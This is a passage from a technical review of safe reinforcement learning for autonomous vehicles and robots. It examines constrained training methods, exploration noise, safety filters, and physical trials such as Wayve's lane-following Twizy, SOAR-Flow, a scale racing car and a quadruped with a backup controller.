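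Belouadah and colleagues also tried four starting values and four learning rates for the penalty multiplier with both methods. For CSPO, starting values from 0.001 to 0.05 led to similar final results, while 0.1 made the policy too cautious to ever use its full cost allowance. PPO-Lagrangian was more sensitive to the starting value. High values often made it overly cautious, and low ones could lead to long violations or oscillation. Changing the multiplier's learning rate mostly affected early training for CSPO but caused larger swings in cost for PPO-Lagrangian. They report these results as learning curves for a few representative tasks, so it is hard to say how much more robust CSPO is.

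CSPO reduces the need to tune the multiplier but introduces α, which the experiments set to 0.3 for navigation and 0.85 for walking and running robots. Setting α automatically from the size of the violation worked about as well for safety but didn't consistently improve the reward. Driving poses a further problem because ‖∇g‖ becomes unreliable when costs are rare. If most batches of drives contain no collision, the algorithm has little data for estimating how a change in steering affects collisions.

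Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, apply another technique from control engineering, called active disturbance rejection control. Their algorithm continuously estimates everything that pushes the cost up or down apart from the price, and adjusts the price to cancel it. It also tightens the limit gradually. If the cost starts at 45 and is steady, the limit is 25 and t counts updates, the target at update t is

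25 + 20(1 + ct)e^(−ct)

With the tightening speed c set to 0.1, the target falls to 39.7 after 10 updates, 33.1 after 20 and 25.8 after 50. A policy that followed this target exactly would accumulate about 400 units of excess cost, so using it on a real road would mean deliberately exceeding the limit.

The experiments tested the method with several learning algorithms on two tasks, one in which a car pushes a box and one in which a racing car has to reach goals. The table gives the percentage of training during which the policy was over the limit. TRPO, like PPO, learns only from drives with its latest policy, while TD3 also reuses older data.

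| Algorithm and task | Ordinary multiplier | PID | Disturbance rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, pushing | 68 | 62 | 42 |
| PPO, racing car | 81 | 72 | 47 |
| TRPO, pushing | 55 | 45 | 29 |
| TRPO, racing car | 64 | 49 | 34 |
| TD3, pushing | 81 | 70 | 41 |
| TD3, racing car | 75 | 73 | 71 |

The new method did best in every row, although its improvement for TD3 on the racing car was smaller than the variation between runs. It calculates one of its settings, the speed at which it estimates disturbances, from the observed costs. With a constant target, its update has the same form as PID control, so the gains come from the gradual target and the automatic setting. Without the gradual target, PPO's violation rate on the racing car rose from 33% to 65%.

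The remaining settings still strongly affect the results. On the same task, the violation rate rose from 20% to 70% when the setting that controls the response to the current excess went from 0.01 to 1. Rates ranged from 33% to 63% for tightening speeds between 0.05 and 0.25. All of these were below the 79% for PID in the same test, so even a badly tuned version may improve on PID. However, the full method's violation rate was 33% in this test and 47% in the main comparison, which suggests that small differences between settings mean little. Like CSPO, the method replaces a sensitive multiplier rate with other settings that developers have to tune.

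### What the convergence proofs require

The standard proofs that constrained training reaches a good policy within the safety limit assume that the critic learns fastest, the policy more slowly and the multiplier slowest. The critic can then evaluate the current policy before it changes, and the policy can adapt to the current multiplier. The proofs also require each learning rate to meet the Robbins-Monro conditions, and the ratio of each slower rate to the next faster one to shrink to zero.

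For example, the rates at update t could be t^−0.6 for the critic, t^−0.8 for the policy and 1/t for the multiplier. After a million updates, they are about 0.00025, 0.000016 and 0.000001. If the road surface then changes and the cost rises to 20 above the limit, the multiplier takes about 105,000 further updates to rise by 2. In that time, the policy would accumulate about 2.1 million units of excess cost. Stooke and colleagues also object that with a slow multiplier, many policies may break the limit before the penalty takes full effect.

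Belouadah and colleagues prove convergence for the opposite order, with the multiplier learning faster than the policy, in a simplified version of CSPO. The penalty can then respond quickly, but the policy's learning rate has to shrink with the fourth power of the accuracy required. A result ten times more accurate needs a policy learning rate 10,000 times lower, so the policy would be very slow to respond to the new penalty.

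In practice, developers use constant rates that don't meet the standard conditions. Belouadah et al. and Zhang et al. (2022) both set the critic and policy rates to 0.0003 in their multiplier methods. The proofs therefore don't show that a slow multiplier is safe in these experiments, and the right speed depends on where the learning happens.

In a simulator, a developer can use a slow multiplier if training lasts long enough for it to settle, but there is a danger of freezing the policy at the wrong moment. In the delayed example with η at 0.1, a developer who stopped after 13 updates would release a policy with a cost of 29.5, although the cost had been below the limit a few updates earlier. A single cost measurement within the limit is therefore poor evidence that a policy is ready for release.

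On a physical machine, every unit of excess cost is a real unsafe event, which favours a fast multiplier with damping. But even the fastest multiplier responds only after the algorithm has measured the cost, so it can't prevent the first crash. An average cost limit of 25 in 1,000 steps also allows a car to spend 2.5 of every 100 seconds outside its lane.

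## Simulator experiments on exploration and safety filters

Developers can act before harm occurs, rather than penalizing it afterward, by limiting how far the controller explores or by checking each action before the car executes it. Two experiments varied exploration in traffic simulators but didn't count collisions, so they are weak evidence about safety. Tests of safety filters are more informative, although a filter's reliability depends on how well it predicts what the car will do next.

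### Three noise levels on a simulated street

In *Adaptive Road Configurations for Improved Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions using Reinforcement Learning*, Ye, Feng and colleagues (2023) tested exploration noise with standard deviations of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. Every half hour, their controller decides how much of a street's width to give to pedestrians and how many lanes to leave for self-driving cars. The reward combines car speed, pedestrian speed and the share of the street set aside for pedestrians. It doesn't include collisions, and the experiment didn't measure them.

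The lowest noise worked best. With noise of 0.2, the reward passed 2,200 out of a possible 3,000 within five rounds of training. Reaching that level took about 40 more rounds with noise of 0.4 and about 90 more with noise of 0.6. The best reward was also about 2% higher at the lowest noise.

The noise shrank by only 1% per round, so the noisiest run needed about 110 of the 150 training rounds to reach the noise level at which the calmest run started. The rewards recorded in training also include the effect of the noise, so a good policy with a lot of noise can score worse than a mediocre one with little. To compare the policies fairly, a developer would test each one after training with the noise switched off.

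### Learning and unlearning danger

Developers usually lower epsilon as training proceeds. *The Evolution of Criticality in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Karpenahalli Ramakrishna, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of doing so. A fixed schedule lowers epsilon along a set curve, while an adaptive schedule lowers it only when the average reward beats its previous best and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

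The experiments recorded the reward and the criticality, which is the variance of the critic's scores across the available actions. If the critic scores three actions at 8, 8 and 2, the variance is 8, so the choice matters a great deal. With scores of 8.0, 7.9 and 7.8, the variance is below 0.01.

A simpler test used a maze with a narrow gap between two cliffs. Moving up or down inside the gap always ends the episode with a reward of −1, and reaching the goal earns 10. Agents on both the fixed and the adaptive schedule entered the gap about 6,000 times and ended with similar rewards. The critic learned that the gap was critical under both schedules, but retained that knowledge only under the adaptive one.

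If the variance in the gap really fell, the critic was wrong. For example, if moving along the gap is worth about 8 and moving up or down is worth −1, the variance is about 20, and further training can't reduce it because the cliffs stay where they are. But the published maps show criticality relative to the rest of the maze, so the gap may have faded on the maps because other places became more critical.

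The highway test used the driving simulator Highway-env, with five agents per schedule. Karpenahalli Ramakrishna and colleagues measured criticality in four hand-made scenes in which surrounding cars left few safe choices. Under the fixed schedule, criticality rose until about episode 1,000 and then fell in all four scenes, even though the reward was still improving. Under the adaptive schedule, criticality stayed high or rose in three of the four scenes, although it varied strongly between agents in one of those three.

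The highway and maze tests suggest that varied experience of critical situations preserves the critic's knowledge of them, but they differ on how much random exploration that requires. The adaptive schedule extended exploration on the highway, whereas in the maze it lowered epsilon faster than the fixed schedule did. The maze agents on the fixed schedule tried the fatal moves more often.

In traffic, criticality can fall because a policy has learned to recover from mistakes. If it can brake after a bad lane change, it loses less by making one, so its action scores should move closer together. High criticality can reflect an uncertain critic, as Karpenahalli Ramakrishna and colleagues point out. However, when two actions have similar scores, a small error can reverse the choice between them. Counting crashes in the four scenes would have shown whether such reversals occurred.

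### Jerky noise and smooth noise

The timing of the noise matters as well as its size. Suppose a car receives ten steering commands a second, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 degree. If every command has a fresh random error, the steering angle keeps jumping back and forth, which is uncomfortable for passengers and wears out the steering motor. Correlated noise carries over part of the previous error:

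new error = ρ × old error + √(1 − ρ²) × fresh error

The standard deviation is still 1 degree, but the errors now change gradually. The table compares the two kinds of noise when the policy itself holds the steering still:

| | Fresh error each time | Correlated error (ρ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Typical jump between commands | 1.4° | 0.45° |
| Movement of the steering per hour | 41,000° | 13,000° |
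| Typical average error over one second | 0.32° | 0.85° |

Correlated noise cuts steering movement by about two-thirds, but the errors no longer cancel out within a second, so the car tries longer manoeuvres and strays further from its line. Switching from fresh to correlated noise therefore increases exploration, even if the reported standard deviation stays the same.

Noise can also depend on the car's situation. For example, the algorithm might draw a random rule at the start of a drive, such as steering an extra degree to the left for every metre the car is right of centre, and keep that rule until the drive ends. The same position then always produces the same deviation, so the commands change only as fast as the car moves. Each drive also tests one consistent alternative, which makes it easier to tell whether that alternative was better. The drawback is that a bad rule, such as one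 that steers the car away from the centre, stays in force for the whole drive unless something stops the car.

### How a safety filter works

A safety filter can stop such a mistake whatever the form of the noise. Suppose a car is travelling at 12 metres per second, and a stationary lorry is 18 metres ahead. If the car can brake at 6 metres per second squared, it needs 12 metres to stop. The developer also wants 2 metres left over. The spare distance is

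h = gap − speed² / (2 × 6) − 2 = 18 − 12 − 2 = 4 metres

Engineers call h a barrier function. While it is zero or more, the car can still stop in time.

The policy now proposes accelerating at 2 metres per second squared. The filter first predicts that, a tenth of a second later, the car would be travelling at 12.2 metres per second with a gap of 16.8 metres, and h would have fallen to 2.4 metres.

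The filter then checks the barrier condition, which limits how quickly the car may use up its spare distance:

next h ≥ (1 − κ) × current h

With κ at 0.2, the next h must be at least 3.2 metres, so the proposed acceleration fails. The filter replaces it with the closest acceleration that passes, which is braking at 2 metres per second squared.

A lower κ makes the filter more restrictive. With κ at 0.5, the filter would have let the car accelerate, while at 0.05 it would have made the car brake at 5 metres per second squared. Each of these settings keeps the car able to stop if the prediction is right, but a low κ makes it brake long before it has to.

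The last step is to store the experience for learning. The stored action should normally be the braking that the car executed, because that produced the result. If the learner stores the proposed acceleration instead, the critic learns that accelerating towards a lorry is harmless. However, storing the executed action leaves the data with no examples of what the rejected action would have done, so the critic has to extrapolate its value and the policy may keep proposing it.

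### A predictive filter for a drifting car

The braking filter looks only one step ahead, whereas a predictive safety filter looks several steps ahead and accepts an action only if it can find a safe plan that starts with that action. Zhou, Zarrouki and colleagues built one for a simulated car drifting through a bend, starting at 60 kilometres per hour (*Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning*, 2025).

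The policy outputs the curvature the car should follow and an estimate of the road's friction ten times a second. A conventional controller turns these into steering and driving force. The filter checks only the curvature. It plans ten points ahead and looks for a curvature that keeps the car within 1.5 metres of the intended path and within about 11 degrees of the right heading, while staying as close as possible to the one the policy proposed.

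The filter improved the trained policy, reducing its average heading error by 42% and its average distance from the path by 26%. The reward also rose faster during training and ended higher. Training took about 19 hours instead of 17, because the computer had to solve a planning problem at every decision. However, Zhou and colleagues don't report how often the car left its safe range, with or without the filter. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that a filter can speed up learning than that it prevents unsafe events.

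In an early training episode, the filter heavily changed the policy's curvature, but the car still strayed more than 5 metres from the path, which ended the episode. That cutoff is more than three times the filter's own limit. The filter may have failed because it assumes a constant speed and sliding angle over its planning period, which is unrealistic when an untrained policy is in control. Another possible reason is that the filter doesn't check the friction estimate. If the estimate is wrong, the controller may aim for a drift that the tyres can't sustain.

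The trained system was also less accurate on tracks it wasn't trained on. Its typical distance from the path was between 0.26 and 0.39 metres on three new tracks, compared with 0.13 metres on the training track. It still did better than a conventional planner on all three, but the new tracks had similar curvature to the training track.

### Falling back on a cautious policy

A filter can also hand over to a different policy instead of correcting single actions. In SOOPER, the method of Wendl and colleagues, a cautious policy takes over when a pessimistic forecast of total harm exceeds the limit. The forecast uses several neural networks, each trained to predict how the car will move. At every step, the algorithm makes the forecast pessimistic by adding a multiple of the networks' disagreement to the predicted harm. If the predicted harm is 0.02, the disagreement is 0.01 and the multiplier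 is 5, the forecast for that step is 0.07. As the networks are trained on more data, they disagree less, and the learner can go further before the cautious policy takes over.

The multiplier in the safety proof is too large for practical use. Suppose four numbers describe the car's state, the discount factor is 0.99, harm is at most 1 per step, and the confidence factor is 2. Even if the uncertainty about the car's motion is only 1% as large as ordinary random disturbances, the multiplier adds 5.9 to the forecast at every step. The cautious policy would then drive almost all the time.

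Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks, including a racing car. They trained each cautious policy in a simulator whose physics differed from the test's, and ran every method with five seeds. SOOPER was the only one of the four methods that stayed within the cost limit on all five tasks. It also stayed within the limit when they added random errors of up to 0.25 to commands that ranged from −1 to 1, although the cautious policies had trained without them. Like other cost limits, these applied only to average harm.

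Another experiment varied how cautious the starting policy was. On a task in which a robot has to reach goals while avoiding hazards, SOOPER started from three policies, each prepared for a different gap between the simulator and the test. The policies performed differently at first, but SOOPER reached the best performance from all three without exceeding the limit, so a very cautious starting policy didn't prevent good results on this task.

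The kind of fallback made more difference. In another test, Wendl and colleagues halved the size of the goal, which made it harder to find. With a fallback that only braked, the robot stayed within the limit but learned more slowly than with SOOPER, even though both learners started from the same trained policy. Learners that started without a trained policy failed to solve the task in 200 episodes with either kind of fallback. Braking only keeps the robot safe, while a policy that can already reach the goal, if imperfectly, can also bring the robot to places where it has something to learn.

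SOOPER also worked on a remote-controlled racing car that had to drive around three tyres to reach a goal. Over five training runs, the car's reward rose to roughly double that of the cautious policy, and its average harm stayed within the limit throughout. The car was small, and because the obstacles didn't move, the test didn't involve predicting other people, which is the hardest problem in traffic.

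### Exploring optimistically within a cost limit

Random noise spends much of its time on actions that are unlikely to be useful. Optimistic exploration instead shifts each command towards actions that might earn more reward, giving them the benefit of the doubt where the critics disagree. The most promising direction may also be the most dangerous, such as accelerating into a small gap in traffic. Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, therefore limit the shift. Where the expected cost is below the limit and the shift would raise it, their method, COX-Q, allows at most

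shift = (cost limit − expected cost) / rise in cost per unit of shift

For example, suppose the limit is 1.0 and the expected cost is 0.6. If steering further left raises the cost by 0.2 per degree, the car may shift its steering at most 2 degrees to the left. Once the expected cost is above the limit, COX-Q allows no shift that would raise the cost further.

In that case, COX-Q also adjusts the direction of the shift so that it neither raises the estimated cost nor lowers the estimated reward. It can usually find such a direction when the car controls both steering and speed, but it may not when the car controls only speed, because the reward may favour accelerating while the cost favours braking. If it finds no such direction, the shift is zero.

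Li and colleagues tested COX-Q in SMARTS, a driving simulator in which other cars react to the learner. The learner had to overtake on a two-lane highway or cross one of two kinds of junction without traffic lights. They compared COX-Q with CAL, which estimates costs cautiously but doesn't explore optimistically, and with a version of ORAC, which explores optimistically without limiting the cost. The table shows the number of collisions and departures from the road during about 500,000 training steps and during 2,000 test drives.

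| Scenario | Training: CAL | ORAC | COX-Q | Tests: CAL | ORAC | COX-Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | 1,544 | 3,215 | 1,665 | 193 | 100 | 103 |
| Crossroads | 739 | 3,589 | 1,123 | 24 | 19 | 14 |
| T-junction | 1,675 | 3,837 | 1,794 | 36 | 33 | 21 |

Limiting the shift cut unsafe events in training by 48% to 69% compared with ORAC. COX-Q still had more unsafe events than CAL during training in every scenario, but fewer in the tests. This trade-off is worthwhile in a simulator but may not be on a road. At the crossroads, COX-Q had 384 more unsafe events than CAL in training and 10 fewer in 2,000 test drives. If the training had taken place on a real road, the car would have needed about 77,000 later drives to make up for the extra unsafe events.

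Li and colleagues trained each method only once per scenario because training took so long. A test of 2,000 drives measures one policy well, but another seed might have reversed some of the smaller differences. The large reduction compared with ORAC is more convincing because it appears in all three scenarios. Even the best result was 14 unsafe events in 2,000 crossings, or about one in 143. The overtaking figures are worse partly because cars in SMARTS change lanes instantly and without signalling, so the learner has no warning.

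ORAC also had the most hesitant policy. When overtaking, it failed to reach the goal within 60 seconds in 887 of the 2,000 test drives, while this never happened with COX-Q. Frequent unsafe events during training therefore don't necessarily lead to a bold policy.

COX-Q depends on a good estimate of future cost. In navigation tasks where costs were rare, the critics underestimated them early on, and the robots exceeded the cost limit in both training and tests, with little difference between exploration methods. Li and colleagues conclude that poor cost estimates are the main obstacle in such tasks. The same problem is likely in driving, where collisions are rare.

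### How filters fail

In the braking example, the filter assumes the car can brake at 6 metres per second squared. On a wet road, it might manage only 4 and would then need 18 metres to stop from 12 metres per second, which is exactly the gap to the lorry. The filter still calculates 4 metres to spare and brakes gently at 2 metres per second squared. A tenth of a second later, the car needs 17.4 metres to stop and has 16.8, so it can no longer avoid the lorry. A developer can prevent this by assuming the worst grip the car might meet, but the filter would then brake far too early on dry roads.

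Sometimes no correction can satisfy a filter's constraints. If a pedestrian steps out 9 metres ahead of the same car on a dry road, the car needs 12 metres to stop, so no command satisfies the barrier condition. Full braking still reduces the speed at impact from 12 metres per second to 6, but the filter has to include a rule for this case. The drifting filter has a similar gap. Training continued with the car up to 5 metres from its path, but beyond 1.5 metres the car's current position already breaks the constraints as Zhou and colleagues print them, so no plan can satisfy them.

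A policy can also come to depend on the filter. If the filter always prevents the crash, a learner that stores its proposed actions isn't trained to stop proposing dangerous ones. Zhou and colleagues' published procedure stores the proposed curvature. This is consistent as long as the filter stays in place, because the policy learns how the car behaves with the filter. But they also suggest that a developer could save computing time by removing the filter after enough training. In the episodes they show, the filter made fewer corrections as training went on, which is encouraging but doesn't mean the policy is safe in the rare situations where it still needs correcting.

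Wendl and colleagues tested one remedy in SOOPER, which trains its policy inside a learned model of the environment. SOOPER ends a simulated run whenever the cautious policy would have taken over, and gives the learner only the reward that the cautious policy could be expected to earn. This discourages the learner from triggering the fallback. With this feature, safety costs fell and the learner used the fallback less and less. When Wendl and colleagues removed it, the policy continued to incur high costs on two tasks, balancing a pole and driving the racing car.

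Penalizing the policy for each correction is also meant to reduce its reliance on the filter. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier work on drones by Bejarano and colleagues, who combined a filter with such a penalty and safe restarts, and almost eliminated violations. The size of the penalty also has to be tuned. If it is too small, the policy still relies on the filter, and if it is too large, the policy avoids any situation in which the filter might act, including ones it needs to learn about.

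Restricting exploration too much can stop it altogether. COX-Q has an optional rule that reduces the largest permitted shift whenever recent costs are above the limit. In the driving tests, the limit was 0.01 and a single collision cost 10, so costs were above the limit throughout training. Li and colleagues switched the rule off because it would have reduced the shift to zero, disabling their exploration method. With a near-zero limit, such a rule would stop a learner from exploring while it is still unsafe.

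These experiments also don't show how far a filter allows a developer to relax the other settings, because Zhou and colleagues used a single noise setting, with a standard deviation of 0.2. They would have needed to repeat the training at several noise levels, with and without the filter, to find out whether the filter makes noisier exploration safe or only improves a policy that was already exploring moderately.

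## Trials on physical vehicles

Few researchers have let a physical vehicle learn while it moves, because crashes can injure people and damage machines. Those who did relied on a safety driver, a conventional controller or a filter to stop dangerous actions. Their trials show that this kind of learning is possible, but provide little evidence on how far to limit the learning rate or exploration.

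### A car that learned to follow a lane

In 2018, engineers at the British company Wayve trained a car by trial and error on a real road. *Learning to Drive in a Day* (Kendall, Hawke and colleagues, 2018) describes this as the first use of deep reinforcement learning on a full-sized car. An earlier project had taught a car to follow a GPS path in an area without obstacles, but Wayve's policy had to find the lane from a camera image.

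The vehicle was a Renault Twizy, a 500-kilogram, two-seat electric car. It drove on a 250-metre stretch of private road with a safety driver on board. The policy received the camera image, speed and steering angle, and chose a steering angle and target speed. An episode ended when the driver took control or the car exceeded 10 kilometres an hour, and the driver then returned the car to the centre of the lane. The reward at each step was the forward speed, so the total for an episode reflected how far the car drove on its own.

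Kendall and colleagues first built a simulator of country roads, which they used to tune the learning rates, the number of updates between episodes and the rule for ending an episode. They found that ending episodes early led to better policies. They don't publish the learning rates. Between episodes, the computer made 250 updates, each based on 64 stored steps, which took about 25 seconds while the driver repositioned the car. The policy therefore never changed during a drive, but the driver faced a new one almost every time. If an episode ended for an unrelated reason, such as another driver wanting to use the road, the safety driver could undo it and restore the previous policy.

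They also clipped the gradient at 0.005, which stops one surprising drive from causing a huge update. With plain gradient descent and a learning rate of 0.001, no parameter would move by more than 0.000005 in one update. The clip offers less protection with Adam, which rescales gradients and so largely cancels the reduction.

The car explored with correlated noise:

new noise = old noise + θ(μ − old noise) + σ × fresh error

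Here μ is the long-run average, θ is how strongly the noise returns to that average, and the fresh error has a standard deviation of 1. The best settings in the simulator were θ = 0.6 and σ = 0.4. If μ is zero, each noise value is 0.4 times the previous one plus 0.4 times a fresh error. The long-run variance v satisfies v = 0.16v + 0.16, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.44, a lot of noise for a steering command that ranges from −1 to 1. About one command in three would differ from the policy's choice by more than 0.44.

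The exploration noise had a half-life of 250 episodes. If that refers to its size, the noise had fallen by only about 3% when one version of the trial ended after 11 episodes, and by about 9% when the other ended after 35. The car therefore explored at almost full strength throughout training. The engineers switched the noise off for the test drives.

Kendall and colleagues describe a trade-off between useful noise and the safety driver's comfort. The driver can anticipate small deviations that quickly die out, but larger ones take the car into more varied situations. How the drive feels depends on both θ and σ. With the same σ, lowering θ from 0.6 to 0.1 would raise the noise's standard deviation to 0.92, and the steering would often hit its limits. Comfort also matters for safety, because a driver who can't anticipate the noise will find it harder to tell a harmless wobble from a failing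 policy.

For the real car, they kept the other settings but readjusted the exploration noise so that the Twizy moved much as the simulated car had. They didn't publish the new values, so the figure of 0.44 applies only to the simulator.

The car learned quickly, especially when a second network first compressed the image into a short list of numbers. The engineers trained this second network on five episodes of random driving.

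| Controller | Training episodes | Training distance | Training time | Test distance per intervention | Interventions in test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | – | – | – | 7.35 m | 34 |
| Driving straight | – | – | – | 22.7 m | 11 |
| Learned from full image | 35 | 298.8 m | 37 min | 143.2 m | 1 |
| Learned from compressed image | 11 | 195.5 m | 15 min | No intervention | 0 |

The most successful policy had driven less than 200 metres in training before it completed the 250-metre road. The simulator was a better guide to which settings would work on the road than to which input would. In simulation, the car learned from full images within 10 episodes and compressing them helped little, but on the road compression cut the number of episodes needed by two-thirds.

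These are the best results for each version, on the same road the car had trained on. If interventions occur at random, a 250-metre run without one shows with 95% confidence only that the car averages more than 83 metres between them. The trial also didn't compare different learning rates or noise levels on the road, so it doesn't show whether lower settings would have led to fewer interventions.

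### Starting from demonstrations

The Twizy began learning with no driving experience, which is why the driver had to step in so often. Learning from demonstrations avoids much of this early danger, but online updates can then ruin what the vehicle already does well. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *Beyond Safe Execution* with SOAR-Flow, a method they tested on an uncrewed ground vehicle.

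A human driver recorded 24 demonstrations of passing an obstacle, 12 on each side. The policy learned to imitate them, then kept learning on the vehicle. Ten times a second, it chose a nearby point to drive towards, a safety filter checked or corrected that choice, and a conventional controller worked out the steering and speed.

The online training used two new layouts. In one, an obstacle blocked a route the driver had demonstrated. In the other, the vehicle had to make a figure of eight around two obstacles, so it had to leave the first turn in a good position for the second. In *From Learning to Mastery* (2025), an earlier study from the same group, a vehicle started with an untrained policy and a human took over when necessary. It behaved very randomly for the first 10,000 steps and needed frequent takeovers, which the later study's demonstrations and filter were meant to avoid. By 80,000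 steps it could complete its route alone. At ten steps a second, that would be about 17 minutes of random behaviour and 2.2 hours of training.

### How online learning can ruin a good policy

A policy that imitates careful driving can get worse when its critic misestimates the value of its actions. Suppose a demonstrated route earns 350 points, but a pessimistic critic values it at 250. The vehicle then tries another route that earns 300. If the critic learns this value before it corrects its estimate for the demonstrated route, the policy will abandon the better route. A critic can also overestimate an action for which it has little data. A lower learning rate slows the resulting change in the policy but doesn't correct the critic's mistake.

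An earlier method, Cal-QL, limits the pessimism. It pushes the value of an action down only while that value is above the reward that a recorded drive actually earned from that point on. SOAR-Flow makes this cutoff gradual. The strength of the push is

Φ((Q − b) / σ)

where Q is the critic's estimate, b is the recorded reward, σ is now the predicted variation in reward, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With b at 300 and σ at 20, the push has a strength of 0.69 for an action valued at 310 and 0.31 for one valued at 290. Under Cal-QL, the strengths would be 1 and 0, so a small change in the estimate could switch the push on or off.

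SOAR-Flow also trains the policy to copy the filter's corrections and to avoid situations that will need more of them. The weight on this guidance rises when the algorithm predicts heavy use of the filter and falls otherwise. Like the adjustable safety penalties in constrained training, this weight has its own adaptation rate. Li and colleagues don't publish that rate or the other learning rates.

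The experiments measured the damage from online updates in the MetaDrive simulator, with five seeds and a million training steps per run. The filter was on during training. The table gives results from after training, with the filter off for every measurement except how often it made corrections.

| Policy | Reward | Safe drives | Decisions corrected by the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy, no online learning | 309 | 70% | 3.3% |
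| Updated from the critic's values only | 278 | 42% | 37.1% |
| SOAR-Flow without calibration | 338 | 92% | 2.5% |
| SOAR-Flow without copying corrections | 336 | 86% | 5.0% |
| Full SOAR-Flow | 352 | 100% | 0.7% |

The second policy got worse even though a filter supervised all its training. Its safety cost during training was also about 100 times that of the full method, so the filter didn't prevent every unsafe event. Calibration helped, but the version without it still improved on the starting policy, so poor calibration can't explain the whole decline. The policy also needed some signal from the filter about which actions were dangerous.

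### Results with and without the filter

On the physical vehicle, Li and colleagues trained with three seeds and ran 20 test drives per method on each layout. They then froze the final policy and tested it on a right-angled bend with two obstacles, a layout they had kept out of the demonstrations, training and tuning. The table gives the percentage of drives that reached the goal safely. The learned policies drove without the filter, but the conventional controller still followed the points they chose.

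| Controller | Blocked route | Figure of eight | Unseen bend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed controller with safety checks | 100% | 95% | 85% |
| Starting policy | 85% | 65% | 55% |
| Gaussian-DSAC, another online learner | 95% | 90% | 90% |
| SOAR-Flow | 100% | 100% | 95% |

The improvement over the starting policy is convincing. On the unseen bend, SOAR-Flow succeeded in 19 of 20 drives, compared with 11 for the starting policy. Its lead over the other two controllers on that bend is only one or two drives, which could easily be chance. Even 20 successes out of 20 are compatible with a true failure rate of 14%. Li and colleagues also don't give the results for each seed, so the totals could combine a good training run with a weaker one.

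The filter corrected 0.68% of SOAR-Flow's decisions on the blocked route, compared with 2.46% for Gaussian-DSAC and 4.31% for the starting policy. At ten decisions a second, that is about one correction every 15 seconds for SOAR-Flow and one every 2.3 seconds for the starting policy. SOAR-Flow also completed all 20 drives on this layout without the filter, so most of the filter's corrections to its decisions probably preserved a safety margin rather than prevented an imminent crash.

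The policy completed the figure of eight in 15.4 seconds on average, compared with 16.7 for the fixed controller. It didn't gain speed by passing closer to obstacles, since its smallest clearance was slightly larger, at 0.80 metres compared with 0.78.

The fixed controller hit the second obstacle in at least one drive on the unseen bend, although it used the same kind of safety check as the filter. Such checks depend on an accurate model of the vehicle. For example, if the filter requires the vehicle to keep at least 90% of its safety margin at each step, but the model can be wrong by 5 centimetres per step, then by the bound that Li and colleagues prove, the errors could add up until the vehicle is 50 centimetres past the limit. Their results for the physical vehicle don't include a count of unsafe events during online learning, which would be the most direct test of the protection.

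### A racing car with a high learning rate

In *Drive Fast, Learn Faster*, Hildisch, Ghignone and colleagues (2025) trained a one-tenth-scale racing car on the track without pre-training in a simulator. They used soft actor-critic with a learning rate of 0.003, ten times the policy learning rate that Belouadah and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues used in their simulator experiments on safety penalties. The on-board computer made 32 updates a second and passed the latest policy to the controls once a second, so the car's behaviour changed while it was driving.

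The car could tolerate this partly because the policy could only make limited adjustments to the commands of a conventional controller. It could change the steering by up to 9 degrees in either direction, while the conventional controller could use 24. It could also lower the target speed by up to 0.5 metres per second or raise it by up to 2. These limits also applied during exploration, because soft actor-critic explores by choosing its adjustments partly at random. A bad update could still send the car off the track, because an extra 2 metres per second is dangerous in a tight bend.

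A second form of protection became less strict as the car improved. If the car left the track or pointed too far from its intended direction, the conventional controller took over and brought it back. The permitted angle ranged from 30 to 90 degrees. It grew by about 3 degrees after each clean lap and shrank by the same amount when the car left the track, so moving from the strictest limit to the loosest took at least 21 clean laps. The track limits were virtual lines with a run-off area beyond them, so the car could cross one without crashing.

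Hildisch and colleagues trained the car three times on each combination of track and tyres. Each training run lasted one battery charge, or 20 to 33 minutes. They tested each policy until it had completed 20 clean laps.

| Track and tyres | Average lap, conventional controller | Average lap, learned policy | Times the learned policy left the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| First track, high grip | 10.50 s | 9.56 s | 2 |
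| First track, low grip | 13.45 s | 12.50 s | 1 |
| Second track, high grip | 8.62 s | 7.97 s | 6 |

In these tests, the learned policies left the track nine times over 180 clean laps, mostly by slightly cutting a corner, while the conventional controller never left it. Five of the nine departures came from a single training run. A racing team might accept such errors in return for faster laps, but cutting a corner on a road could mean hitting a cyclist.

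More training didn't necessarily make the car safer. In a separate experiment, the policy controlled the car without a conventional controller. The car's maximum speed rose by 0.5 metres per second whenever it completed three clean laps in a row. After 29 minutes of training, it averaged 12.3 seconds a lap and didn't leave the track in the test. After 82 minutes, it averaged 10.0 seconds but left the track four times. This was only one training run, but the result makes sense because the policy was rewarded for progress and had learned to drive closer to the limit.

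Hildisch and colleagues also ran the three policies trained on the first track on the second track, without further training. The car left the track 22 times in total, and they had to stop two of the three tests. After about 20 more minutes of learning on the new track, the total fell to four. In this case, a policy that kept learning was safer than one frozen too early, although the conventional controller was safer than both. The researchers don't report how often the car left the track during training, when its behaviour was changing most.

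### A walking robot with a backup controller

Mao, Cai and Sha (2025), in *Real-DRL*, used a lower learning rate, 0.0003 for both the policy and the critic, on a four-legged Unitree A1 robot. They first trained the policy in a simulator, where the robot walked at 0.6 metres per second, and then continued training it on the real robot at 0.35 metres per second. The robot had to keep its speed within 0.6 metres per second of the target and its body height within 12 centimetres of the target height.

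The policy could explore freely in the inner part of this safe range. When the robot reached the edge of that part, a backup controller based on a physical model took over until the robot was well inside again. The policy also learned from the backup controller's actions. Each update included more of these examples the nearer the robot was to its safety limits, so the policy trained on recoveries that would otherwise have been rare in its data.

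Mao and colleagues switched off the backup controller in the 1st and 20th episodes to measure what the policy had learned. By the 20th, after 300 seconds of learning on the robot, the policy could keep the robot safe without help. The robot also remained safe when they tested the full system with kicks, sideways pushes and weights of nearly 2 kilograms dropped on its back. A comparison policy trained in the simulator was unsafe on the real robot, even though its training had included random delays and changes in friction.

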